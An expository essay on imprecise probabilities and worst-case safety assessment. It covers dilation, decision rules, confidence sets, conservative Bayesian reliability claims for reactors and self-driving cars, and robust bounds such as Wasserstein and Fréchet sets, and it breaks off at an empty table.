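A person with a set of probabilities can also become less certain by learning something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White (2010) in which White knows whether a proposition X is true and you know nothing about it. He writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's markings so you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up. What is the probability of heads now?

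Let x be your probability for X. The coin shows "X" either if X is true and it landed heads, which has probability x/2, or if X is false and it landed tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given that the coin shows "X" is (x/2)/(1/2), or x. If the coin shows "not-X", the probability of heads is 1 − x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, seeing either side widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

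This is called *dilation*. In a 1993 paper, Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman characterized the sets of probabilities prone to it. They point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

Suppose you follow the maxmin rule and can bet on heads, winning $10 if right and losing $5 if wrong. Before you see the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 under every distribution in your set, so you plan to take it. After you see it, the bet may be worth −$5, so you refuse. You knew from the start that you would change your mind whatever the coin showed, which makes your choices *dynamically inconsistent*. If you cannot commit to the original plan, following the rule means paying up to $2.50 not to look. Elga notes more generally that the rule sometimes requires people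 to pay to avoid relevant information.

Defenders of sets reply that the side showing is irrelevant to heads only if x is exactly 1/2. People with different values of x will all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss and disagree afterwards, and none of them has reasoned badly. The set represents all of their opinions, which explains why the range widens. This explanation does not restore the value of free information, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele have recovered part of that result.

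Safety engineers could face the same problem. Suppose a machine has a fault on 1% of days. Its warning light is on when there is a fault and off otherwise, unless it is wired backwards, in which case it is on only when there is no fault. Nobody has any evidence about the wiring. If the safety limit is a 5% probability of a fault per day, the machine passes before anyone looks at the light. Afterwards, the upper probability of a fault is 100% whether the light is on or off.

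The best response is to check the wiring. If that is impossible, a policy of ignoring the light and running the machine still has a 1% probability, under every model, of running it with a fault on any given day. But a patient who sees the light come on could fairly ask whether the risk that day is still 1%. The regulator has to say in advance whether the limit applies to the policy as a whole or separately after each possible observation.

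### Belief, choice and approval

These arguments use sets for different purposes. A set can represent what someone believes. It can be part of a decision rule that ranks all the options, such as maxmin expected utility. It can also be used in an acceptance test, which compares the upper probability of harm with the safety limit and returns yes or no.

Dalrymple wants to apply the acceptance test to AI systems and contrasts it with ordinary evaluations, in which testers put a finite list of questions to the system and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. The developer releases the system if that percentage is low enough. But the percentage is an average over the test questions, so it gives little assurance that the system is safe when users prompt it in other ways. Dalrymple would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting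 conditions.

Someone can use this test without having imprecise beliefs. An engineer may have a precise opinion about next year's strongest wind and still require a bridge to survive any wind on an agreed list. Elga's case against imprecise belief therefore doesn't reach the acceptance test, though his bets are a good reason to test whole policies. Nor does the test face the problem of two bets that cannot be compared, because it ranks nothing. The operator can choose among the policies that pass by averaging:

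> Maximize the averaged benefit, provided that the supremum of P(harm) over all m in the set is at most p.

Dalrymple proposes a similar combination of performance and caution. Developers would train a policy to perform well in typical situations, and add a backup policy with stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. The system would switch to the backup whenever the safety check on the main policy failed.

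Two objections do apply fully to the acceptance test. Dilation can overturn an approval if the regulator repeats the test after each observation. The reviewer with the rumour can still block the machine by adding one extreme model.

A limit on harm can reject a machine that would save more people than it harms, and this problem is only partly due to using a set of models. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Doing nothing always meets such a limit, so at least one policy passes. But the specification doesn't count the people whom the AI would have saved. If a machine is known to harm 2% of patients and save another 10%, a 1% limit on harm rejects it even with a single, correct model. A Bayesian who applied the same limit to an average over models would reject it too. Requiring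 the limit to hold under every model in a set makes the problem worse, because it also rejects machines that are too harmful under only some of the models.

### Ways to limit over-caution

Maxmin compares options only by their worst payoff, so it leaves out what the operator gives up by refusing. *Minimax regret* includes this. Under each model, an option's regret is the best option's expected payoff minus its own. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest. Suppose a full run of the machine earns 10 units and causing harm means a loss of 40.

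| Option | Payoff if q = 0.001 | Payoff if q = 0.002 | Payoff if q = 0.004 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 6.2 | 2.7 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

We would shelve the machine under maxmin because its worst payoff is negative, but run it under minimax regret because shelving a good machine would reduce our payoff more than running a bad one.

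However, regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the operator gets a third option, which pays 10 if q is 0.004 and loses 20 otherwise. Its largest regret is 26.2, so an operator using minimax regret rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of running the machine to 13.2 and that of shelving it to 10, so the operator now shelves the machine. The result of an acceptance test should not depend on an option the operator rejects anyway. Minimax regret also led the operator to run the original machine despite a 33.0% probability of harm under one model, so it cannot replace a safety limit. It is better suited to choosing among policies that already meet the limit.

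*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, proposes a way to let evidence reduce the influence of a doubtful model. Dalrymple cites it as relevant to writing specifications. The method gives each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies its expected regret by that weight, and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. New data change the weights in proportion to how well each distribution predicted the data. The best-supported distribution always has a weight of 1, so the weights need not add up to 1.

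Suppose that harm costs 50 instead of 40. The largest regret is now 6.5 for running and 5.2 for shelving, so ordinary minimax regret shelves the machine. After the 1,000 harmless trial operations, the weights are 1 for q = 0.001, 0.37 for 0.002 and 0.05 for 0.004. The largest weighted regret falls to 0.3 for running and stays at 5.2 for shelving, so the operator runs the machine. (Halpern and Leung calculate regret separately for each outcome. Using one regret per model, as here, is a simplification.)

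A different approach requires a larger set when the stakes are higher. Hill (2019) defends this approach in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, using a nested series of sets. The smallest set reflects everything a person believes, however tentatively, and the larger sets keep only the beliefs that the person holds with more confidence.

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) takes an example from a 2021 climate assessment. The assessment gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It puts high confidence in that range, but only medium confidence in the statement that the figure is very likely below 5°C. Under Hill's approach, a planner might rely on the 5°C statement for a cheap and reversible project. For a decision affecting millions of lives, the planner might have to allow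 for distributions that give more probability to higher values.

Evidence can also shrink the set. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, considers discarding priors that predicted the data badly, as in the earlier remedy for inertia. Here the candidate for discarding would be q = 0.004, under which the harmless trial had a probability of only 1.8%.

For the machine, the analyst might consider values of q up to 0.002 if the harm is a minor delay and up to 0.004 if it is an injury, and include the rumoured 0.05 only if the harm is irreversible and widespread. The rumour would then no longer block every use of the machine, but it would still count where a mistake could be catastrophic. Somebody has to decide how much confidence each kind of harm requires, preferably before anyone knows which machines would pass.

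## Where does the set of models come from?

A reviewer's rumour alone put q = 0.05 into the set for the 100-operation machine, which raised the worst-case bound to 99.4%. Test data can justify removing it. If q were 0.05, the chance of 59 trial operations in a row without harm would be under 5%, and the chance of 1,000 would be less than one in 10^22. When there are too few data, the analyst has to rely on expert judgement or knowledge of how the machine works. A wider set is easier to justify but gives a weaker bound.

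### What a thousand harmless trials rule out

A *confidence set* contains the models under which the observed data are not too improbable. Suppose that n trial operations cause no harm. The probability of this result is (1 − q)^n, so the analyst can drop every q for which it is below 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on q:

> q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 trials the upper limit on the probability of harm per operation is 0.0030, so the set excludes 0.004 as well as 0.05. The worst-case bound for the next 100 operations is 25.9%, just above the 25% allowed for the machine. It would pass after another 42 harmless trials. If one of the 1,000 trials had caused harm, the upper limit would have been about 0.0047 and the bound about 38%.

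The 95% describes the method, not this particular machine. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. That is different from a 95% probability that q is below 0.0030. Suppose a factory makes only machines with q = 0.004. About 1.8% of them will get through 1,000 trials without harm, and all of those will have a q above the limit. The method still meets its 95% guarantee, because it gives a false limit for fewer than 5% of the machines tested. To find the probability that a machine that passes has a q below 0.0030, the analyst would need a prior for how common bad machines are.

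A harm bound from a confidence set therefore means little without its confidence level. The same harmless trials support very different bounds on the probability of harm over 100 operations:

| Confidence level | Bound after 1,000 harmless trials | Bound after 10,000 harmless trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 36.9% | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.9% | 6.7% |

An analyst could appear to meet the 25% limit by reporting only the 20.6% figure, so the regulator should fix the confidence level before the trial. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% with the same bound takes only 2.3 times as many trials, and it cuts the method's maximum failure rate from one in twenty to one in a thousand.

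The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) discusses software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. If the software handles 4,602 test demands without failure, its probability of failure on demand is below one in a thousand with 99% confidence. This holds only if the testers notice every failure and each test case is as likely in the tests as in real operation. Doubts about these assumptions lower the confidence by an amount that is harder to calculate.

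### Several outcomes at once

A trial may end in more than two ways, for instance with no harm, a delay or an injury. A model then assigns a probability to each outcome. The *L1 distance* between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and an *L1 confidence region* contains every distribution within L1 distance r of the observed frequencies.

To find r, consider every event that can be made from the outcomes, such as "delay or injury". If two distributions are at distance r, they differ by exactly r/2 on some event and by no more than that on any other. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that an event's observed frequency exceeds its true probability by at least r/2 is at most e^(−nr²/2). With k outcomes there are 2^k − 2 events to check, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. Adding up their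 chances and setting the total to δ, which is 5% for 95% confidence, gives:

> r = √[(2/n) × ln((2^k − 2)/δ)]

For three outcomes, r is 0.098 after 1,000 trials, 0.031 after 10,000 and 0.0098 after 100,000. Halving r takes four times as many trials, whereas halving the zero-failure limit takes only twice as many.

This makes the L1 region poorly suited to bounding rare harm. After 1,000 harmless trials, it still allows a harm probability of 0.049 per operation, which gives a bound of 99.3% over 100 operations. The L1 region would need about 270,000 harmless trials to reach 0.0030, the limit that the zero-failure rule gives after 1,000. Its radius is so large because it must also cover outcomes with nearly even odds, whose frequencies fluctuate much more. An analyst can instead use the zero-failure rule for harm and an L1 region for the common outcomes, dividing the 5% chance of error between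 them.

For a system that acts over time, the analyst needs a region for every combination of state and action. With 1,000 combinations, the analyst can give each a δ of 0.05/1,000, so that all the regions contain the true model at the same time with 95% confidence. The radius after 1,000 trials then rises only from 0.098 to 0.153, but each combination needs its own 1,000 trials, or a million in all.

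An analyst can sometimes shrink the set without new data by recording a known link between probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and another is exactly twice as large. If the analyst records only the two ranges, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.8, the set includes models in which the first probability is 0.4 and the second is 0.2. Recording the link removes those models, and the worst-case bound can only fall or stay the same.

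### Ranges from physics and from experts

Engineers who know how a machine works can make do with less data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers divide a continuous system's states into regions and put an interval around the probability of moving from one region to another. The intervals may come from confidence limits or from Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. If a valve's behaviour can change only slightly per degree, tests at 20°C also show roughly how it behaves at 21°C. But the engineer has to know that limit, and if it is wrong, the set may not contain the true model.

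Bahmani and colleagues show that it matters whether an interval of probabilities includes zero. Suppose the probability that a technician repairs a broken alarm on any given day is between 0.01 and 0.1. Under every model in the set, the technician eventually repairs it. If the interval is 0 to 0.1, the set includes a model in which the technician never does. Lowering the bound from 0.01 to 0 can therefore raise the worst-case probability that the alarm is never repaired from 0 to 1.

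Experts can also supply the range. Bishop and colleagues report that experts struggle to give even one or two points on a probability distribution and are very poor at estimating its extreme tails. Formal elicitation methods try to reduce bias and make the experts' reasoning open to inspection. Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that these methods do not aim to recover a prior probability that exists objectively. An analyst can still check an expert's record on questions with known answers. If only 12 of an expert's last 20 "90% ranges" contained the right answer, the expert's range for the new machine is probably too narrow.

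Another option is to start from a reference model and include everything within a certain distance of it. One common version, called *ε-contamination*, mixes the reference distribution P with any other distribution Q at all:

> (1 − ε)P + εQ

In the worst case, Q makes harm certain, so the bound is (1 − ε)P(harm) + ε. With q = 0.001 as the reference, P(harm) over 100 operations is 9.5%, and an ε of 10% raises the bound to 18.6%. If the contamination applies to the run as a whole, the machine stays within the 25% limit as long as ε is no more than 17.1%. If it applies to each operation separately, the largest acceptable ε is only 0.19%, so a radius can't be interpreted unless the analyst says which of the two it measures.

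The radius can come from a confidence region if there is enough data, or from the errors of earlier models. Suppose engineers built reference models for 19 similar machines and later measured how far off each one was. If the new machine is effectively a random draw from the same group of 20, its model has a 5% chance of having the largest error, so the largest of the 19 past errors serves as a 95% radius. Without either kind of evidence, the analyst can at least report the largest radius at which the machine passes and ask reviewers for a credible model further away. Even if they can't find one, the right model may still lie outside that radius, as Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows.

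### Fixing only part of the prior

Engineers may also have good reasons for confidence that do not come from trials, such as a simple design or a formal proof about part of the software. The confidence set does not include these reasons. A full prior could include them, but would also require probabilities that nobody can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a compromise in which the analyst fixes only the features of the prior that the evidence supports. Among priors with these features, the analyst then finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. The set of models now contains priors over q instead of single values of q.

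Bishop and colleagues developed the idea partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the system had a simpler hardware backup. At one stage people seemed to be arguing that, because they were reasonably confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

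To test this reasoning, suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. The worst prior puts weight 1 − x exactly at y and weight x at certain failure. The averaged probability of failure is then:

> y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

For this to be one in 1,000 when y is one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in y. The informal argument is therefore valid only for someone who is already almost certain of y.

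Some testing helps a great deal, because even one success rules out certain failure. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the averaged probability can be as high as 0.0105. After 50 demands without failure, it is at most 0.00057. The worst prior now puts the remaining 1% of belief at a failure probability of about 0.02, which is high enough to raise the average but low enough to leave a fair chance of 50 tests without failure.

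More testing cannot bring the figure below 0.0005, since the worst prior puts the other 99% at exactly that value. If an expert also gives a 50% prior probability to the software having no faults, the figure can fall to 0.00019 after 1,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a very simple system may be perfect than that a complex one has faults but hardly ever fails.

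Zhao and colleagues use the same method to find the lowest possible confidence that a failure rate q is at most p after n trials without failure. They start from a prior confidence t that q is at most e, the developers' target, which is stricter than p.

The weight t can lie anywhere from 0 to e. Harmless trials favour low values of q, so this weight counts for least after the trials if it all sits at e, where it becomes t(1 − e)^n. The remaining weight, 1 − t, would support the claim if it lay between e and p, so the worst prior puts it above p. There it does most damage just above p, where a harmless trial is most probable, and it becomes (1 − t)(1 − p)^n. By Bayes's rule, the confidence that q is at most p is therefore at least:

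> t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the engineers of the 100-operation machine are 90% confident that q is at most 0.0001, and 1,000 trials cause no harm. They can then be at least 95.7% confident that q is at most 0.001. If it is, the probability of harm over 100 operations is at most about 9.5%. The answer depends heavily on t.

| Prior confidence that q ≤ 0.0001 | Confidence that q ≤ 0.001 after 1,000 harmless trials | Harmless trials needed for 95% confidence |
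|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 5,710 |
| No prior (confidence set) | 63.2% | 2,995 |

The last row uses the other meaning of confidence, so only the amounts of testing each approach requires can be compared. If the engineers disagree about t, they can use the lowest value anyone defends, because lowering t never raises the confidence the formula gives.

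### Self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to deaths caused by self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the hypothetical developer aims to be 100 times safer. An earlier RAND Corporation study, which used confidence limits, found that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With the formula, 69 million miles are enough given 90% prior confidence in the developer's target, but 476 million are needed given 10%.

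The 90% must be justified, and Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with simulations, the record of similar systems, and a separate safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods. They also note that no amount of driving will support a claim stricter than the developer's target. These conditions limit how much the method helps with a system built entirely on machine learning, where engineers may have no verified subsystem to cite as evidence.

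Even with a justified t, the analyst has to find the worst prior again for each new question. After 1,000 harmless trials of the 100-operation machine, with t = 90%, the averaged probability of harm in the next 100 operations can be as high as 1.4%. The prior that is worst for the claim "q is at most 0.01" gives 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior this way is always too optimistic.

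Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the probability of surviving a given number of future demands. They compare a uniform prior with the set of all priors that agree with it on the probabilities of only three ranges of q. To be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 test demands without failure under the uniform prior, and 46,861 in the worst case over the set. If the assessor fixes the probabilities of more and narrower ranges, the worst case approaches the answer from the uniform prior. The roughly tenfold increase in testing therefore comes from leaving out details of the prior that the assessor might not be able to defend.

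### Failures and changes

A single failure can permanently reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. If the engineers have said only that they are 90% confident that q is at most 0.0001, one prior that fits puts the whole 90% at q = 0. One failure rules out q = 0, and no later run of successes can restore that 90%. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a lower limit on the failure rate. They assume at least one fatal event per 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

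With two kinds of failure, a lower limit on the total probability of failure is not enough. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Some priors that respect the limit on the total make false alarms impossible in every good monitor, so one false alarm again reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. If the engineers can justify a lower limit for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, after a failure that follows about 900 billion successes, it takes some 10 trillion further successes to restore confidence. An assessor who did not know which kind of failure had occurred would have asked for about a thousandth of that, making the assessment far too optimistic.

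Moving the car to another city also weakens the evidence. Suppose the 69 million miles without a death were all in city A, and the developer wants to make the same claim about city B. Zhao and colleagues find that the car needs no further driving if the developer is certain that city B is no more dangerous. If the developer is only 99% confident of that, the car needs another 19 million miles in city B, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90% prior confidence was about city A, and it carries over to city B only through the weaker belief that city B is no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar "no-worse-than" belief to cars that drive in the same city in different seasons.

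All these calculations assume that one trial's outcome does not affect the next. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper also examines what happens when the assessor is not sure of this. In that case, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure may only mean that conditions have stayed easy, for example because the weather has been good. The longer the run, the more the worst prior favours that explanation. The operator would then learn more from testing the car in bad weather than from extending the run.

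## How is the worst case computed for a single event?

The worst-case bound is the maximum of P(harm) over the analyst's set of models. It was easy to find for the 100-operation machine because harm becomes more probable as q rises, so the highest q gives the bound. Most sets contain infinitely many distributions and have no obvious worst member. If the analyst knows only limits on probabilities and averages, a computer can usually find the maximum quickly. Finding it can be much harder when parts of the system are independent.

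### Three outcomes

Suppose that a run of a machine ends normally, in a delay or in an injury. Let d be the probability of a delay and i the probability of an injury. An alarm sounds in every run that ends in a delay or an injury and in no others, and the logs put the probability of an alarm between 10% and 20%. The engineers also know that delays are at least three times as probable as injuries:

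> 0.1 ≤ d + i ≤ 0.2, d ≥ 3i, i ≥ 0

Finding the largest i is a *linear program*, because i and all the constraints are linear. On a graph of d against i, the constraints enclose a region with four corners.

| Corner | Delay | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Every point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, or *extreme points*, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst case is therefore at a corner, and here it is 5%. There may be too many corners to list when there are many outcomes. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one where the event's probability is higher, and usually visits only a small fraction of the corners.

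We can also prove the 5% limit without looking at any corner. Since d is at least 3i, d + i is at least 4i, and since d + i is at most 20%, i is at most 5%. This is a *dual* solution, which uses suitable weights to combine the constraints into a limit on the probability of harm. Poorly chosen weights still give a true limit, though a looser one. For instance, ignoring the second constraint only shows that i is at most 20%.

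A search through the models, by contrast, can underestimate the worst case. Suppose a program stops too early, at corner 4, and returns 2.5%. One model in the set does give an injury that probability, so the worst case is at least 2.5%, but here it is 5%. Engineers who rely on the lower figure could approve a dangerous machine. A poor dual solution can only overestimate the worst case, so the only mistake it can lead them to make is rejecting a safe machine. A reviewer can also check a dual solution without trusting the program that found it.

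Another way to get a valid bound is *relaxation*, which means dropping a constraint that makes the problem hard. This enlarges the set, so the maximum cannot fall.

### Sets around a reference model

The previous section gave the bound for ε-contamination, (1 − ε)p + ε, where p is the probability of harm in the reference model. A slightly larger set contains every distribution within *total variation* distance e of the reference, which means that no event's probability differs by more than e. (This is half the L1 distance.) The worst-case bound is:

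> min(1, p + e)

By definition, no distribution in the set can exceed this bound, and shifting a probability of e from harmless outcomes to harmful ones gives a distribution that reaches it. For the 100-operation machine with q = 0.001, p is 9.5%, so a distance of 10% gives a bound of 19.5%, compared with 18.6% for 10% contamination.

Other ways of measuring distance need more calculation. They come mostly from *distributionally robust optimization*, a field that looks for decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field and derive duals for the most common sets. One of these sets limits the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a distribution Q from the reference P:

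> D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

If the divergence is at most r, any positive number λ gives a valid bound on the probability of harm:

> λr + λ ln(1 − p + p × e^(1/λ))

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms.) The best bound comes from minimizing over λ, which is easy because it is a single number. With p at 9.5% and r at 0.05:

| λ | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.3% |
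| 1 | 20.2% |
| 1.16 (the best choice) | 20.0% |
| 2 | 22.0% |

All four bounds are valid, but an engineer who stopped at λ = 0.5 would needlessly reject the machine under a 25% limit. With the same r, an event with a reference probability of one in a million has a worst-case probability of 0.64%.

Kullback–Leibler sets have a serious defect for safety work. The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P, so every distribution in the set gives that outcome zero probability too. If the reference model omits a way for the machine to cause harm, the worst case will also omit it, however large r is. Total variation and contamination sets don't have this problem, provided the analyst has at least listed the outcome.

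### Near misses

None of these sets takes account of how close a harmless outcome was to being harmful. The *Wasserstein distance* does. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a machine causes harm if its peak temperature reaches 100°C, and a reference model gives these probabilities:

| Peak temperature | Probability | Degrees short of harm |
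|---|---|---|
| 100°C or more | 1% | 0 |
| 98°C | 4% | 2 |
| 95°C | 15% | 5 |
| 80°C | 80% | 20 |

Let the set contain every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2°C. To find the worst one, we first move the runs that need the smallest increase to reach 100°C. Moving all the 98°C runs up to 100°C uses 4% × 2 = 0.08 degrees of the allowed distance. The remaining 0.12 degrees is enough to move another 2.4% of runs up from 95°C, so the probability of harm reaches 1% + 4% + 2.4% = 7.4%.

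The dual confirms that nothing in the set is worse. For any λ of zero or more, a valid bound is:

> λr + the reference average of max(0, 1 − λ × distance from harm)

With λ = 0.2 per degree, this is 4% + 1% + 2.4% = 7.4%, as before. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) derives this kind of dual for systems with finitely many states, where the problem is one linear program over the ways of moving probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extends it to any reference distribution with finitely many weighted points, and warns that a radius fixed in advance from the sample size can be pessimistic when there are many variables.

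The best λ is also the rate at which the bound rises with the radius. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses this rate at a radius of zero to measure how sensitive a decision is to errors in the reference model. In the example, increasing the radius from zero to 0.01°C adds 0.5 percentage points to the bound. At a radius of 0.2°C, another 0.01°C adds only 0.2 points, because the remaining runs are further from harm.

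Adding variables need not make the problem harder if harm depends only on a weighted sum of them, such as the total load on a beam. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) shows that the many-dimensional set then reduces exactly to a one-dimensional one. Engineers may also care about how bad the harm is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. When the loss is quadratic and the reference has finitely many points, computing this bound becomes a semidefinite program, which generalizes the linear program and can also be solved efficiently.

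For very rare events, a Wasserstein set can raise the probability enormously. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study a version that averages squared distances, with a normal distribution as the reference. The worst-case probability equals the reference probability of an enlarged harm event, which also includes every outcome within a certain distance of harm. Suppose the radius is a tenth of a standard deviation:

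| Harm begins at | Reference probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.27% |
| 10 standard deviations | under 1 in 10^23 | 0.025% |

Doubling the safety margin divides the worst-case probability by only about 11. Ahn and colleagues prove that for large margins the worst-case probability falls no faster than the inverse square of the margin, while the reference probability falls exponentially. So a claim that the probability of harm is one in a billion depends almost entirely on the shape of the reference distribution far from any data.

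Their method first estimates how far to enlarge the event and then estimates the enlarged event's probability, using random samples concentrated near the harm. Its relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer. But the estimate can still fall below the true worst case, so an engineer who needs a guarantee has to add a margin for sampling error.

### Only a mean and a variance

Sometimes there is no reference model, and the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as the load on a cable. Let X be the load, measured in standard deviations above its mean, and suppose the cable breaks if X is at least k. Then X has mean 0 and variance 1. Consider the function:

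> f(x) = ((1 + kx)/(1 + k²))²

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever x is at least k. Its average is therefore at least the probability that the cable breaks. To find this average, we only need the mean and variance of X, and it comes to (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)². So:

> P(X ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

This is Cantelli's inequality. One distribution reaches the bound exactly by giving probability 1/(1 + k²) to the value k and the rest to −1/k, so no tighter bound is possible without further information. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version for several variables, in which k becomes the distance from the mean to the nearest harmful point after rescaling the variables to be uncorrelated with variance 1. This version holds if the harmful region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

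At three standard deviations the bound is 10%. If the load has a normal distribution, the probability is 0.135%, about 74 times lower. To get the probability down to one in a million, an engineer who assumes a normal distribution needs a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, while one who uses only the mean and variance needs 1,000.

The worst distribution at k = 3 has only two values, with 10% of loads exactly three standard deviations above the mean and 90% a third of a standard deviation below it. No real cable has loads like that, and Kuhn and colleagues note that sets defined by means and variances always include some implausible distributions. An engineer who can justify assuming that the distribution has a single peak can use the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which lowers the bound from 10% to 4.4%, still 33 times the figure for a normal distribution. The rest of the gap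 depends on how quickly large loads become rare, which is hard to learn from data because large loads are so few.

### Two safeguards

A plant has two safeguards, and an accident happens only if both fail. Each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If the engineers know nothing about how the failures are related, they can use the *Fréchet bounds*. For two events A and B:

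> max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The probability of an accident can therefore be anything from 0 to 1%. It reaches 1% if the two safeguards always fail together, for example because the same flood, power cut or software error disables both. Adding a third safeguard with the same failure rate would lower the probability to one in a million if failures were independent, but the worst case would still be 1%.

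Even slight dependence between the two failures can make an accident much more likely. A correlation of 0.1 raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.11%. Engineers usually know something about the dependence, even when they can't assume the failures are independent. If they can show that the second safeguard fails in at most one in ten of the cases where the first has failed, the worst case drops from 1% to 0.1%. This limit is another linear constraint on the probabilities of the four outcomes, so a linear program can include it. To justify it, the engineers have to study what the safeguards share, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew, because testing each one separately would not show how often they fail together.

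### A steel ball and a steel plate

These bounds apply to particular kinds of information. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) treats them as cases of one general problem. The engineer writes down everything known about the system, including any uncertainty about how it responds to its inputs, and computes the largest and smallest probabilities of failure consistent with that information. The system passes if the largest is within the safety limit and fails if the smallest exceeds it. Otherwise the information is insufficient to decide.

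A computer cannot directly search every distribution over a continuous range, because such a distribution has infinitely many adjustable parts. Owhadi and colleagues show that it often doesn't need to. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1, and failure means a value of at least 0.5. They compare finding the highest probability of failure to putting as much weight as possible in the failure region of a seesaw that must balance at the mean. The failure region holds the most weight when all of that weight is exactly at 0.5, where it has the least leverage, and the rest is at 0. The weight at 0.5 is then 0.1/0.5, or 20%, which is the bound from Markov's inequality.

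Their theorem extends this to several independent inputs. If n constraints on averages involve the inputs jointly and none applies to a single input alone, the search needs at most n + 1 points for each input. Each constraint on a single input's distribution adds one more point for that input.

They apply this to experiments at the California Institute of Technology in which a steel ball 1.778 mm wide hits a steel plate. They take the gunner's view, so failure means the ball does not pierce the plate. The plate is between 1.524 and 2.667 mm thick, the ball hits it at up to 30 degrees from head-on, and the ball's speed is between 2.1 and 2.8 km/s. These three inputs are independent, with unknown distributions. The average area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². A formula fitted to 56 experiments gives the area for any combination of inputs.

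| What the engineer uses | Largest probability of failure |
|---|---|
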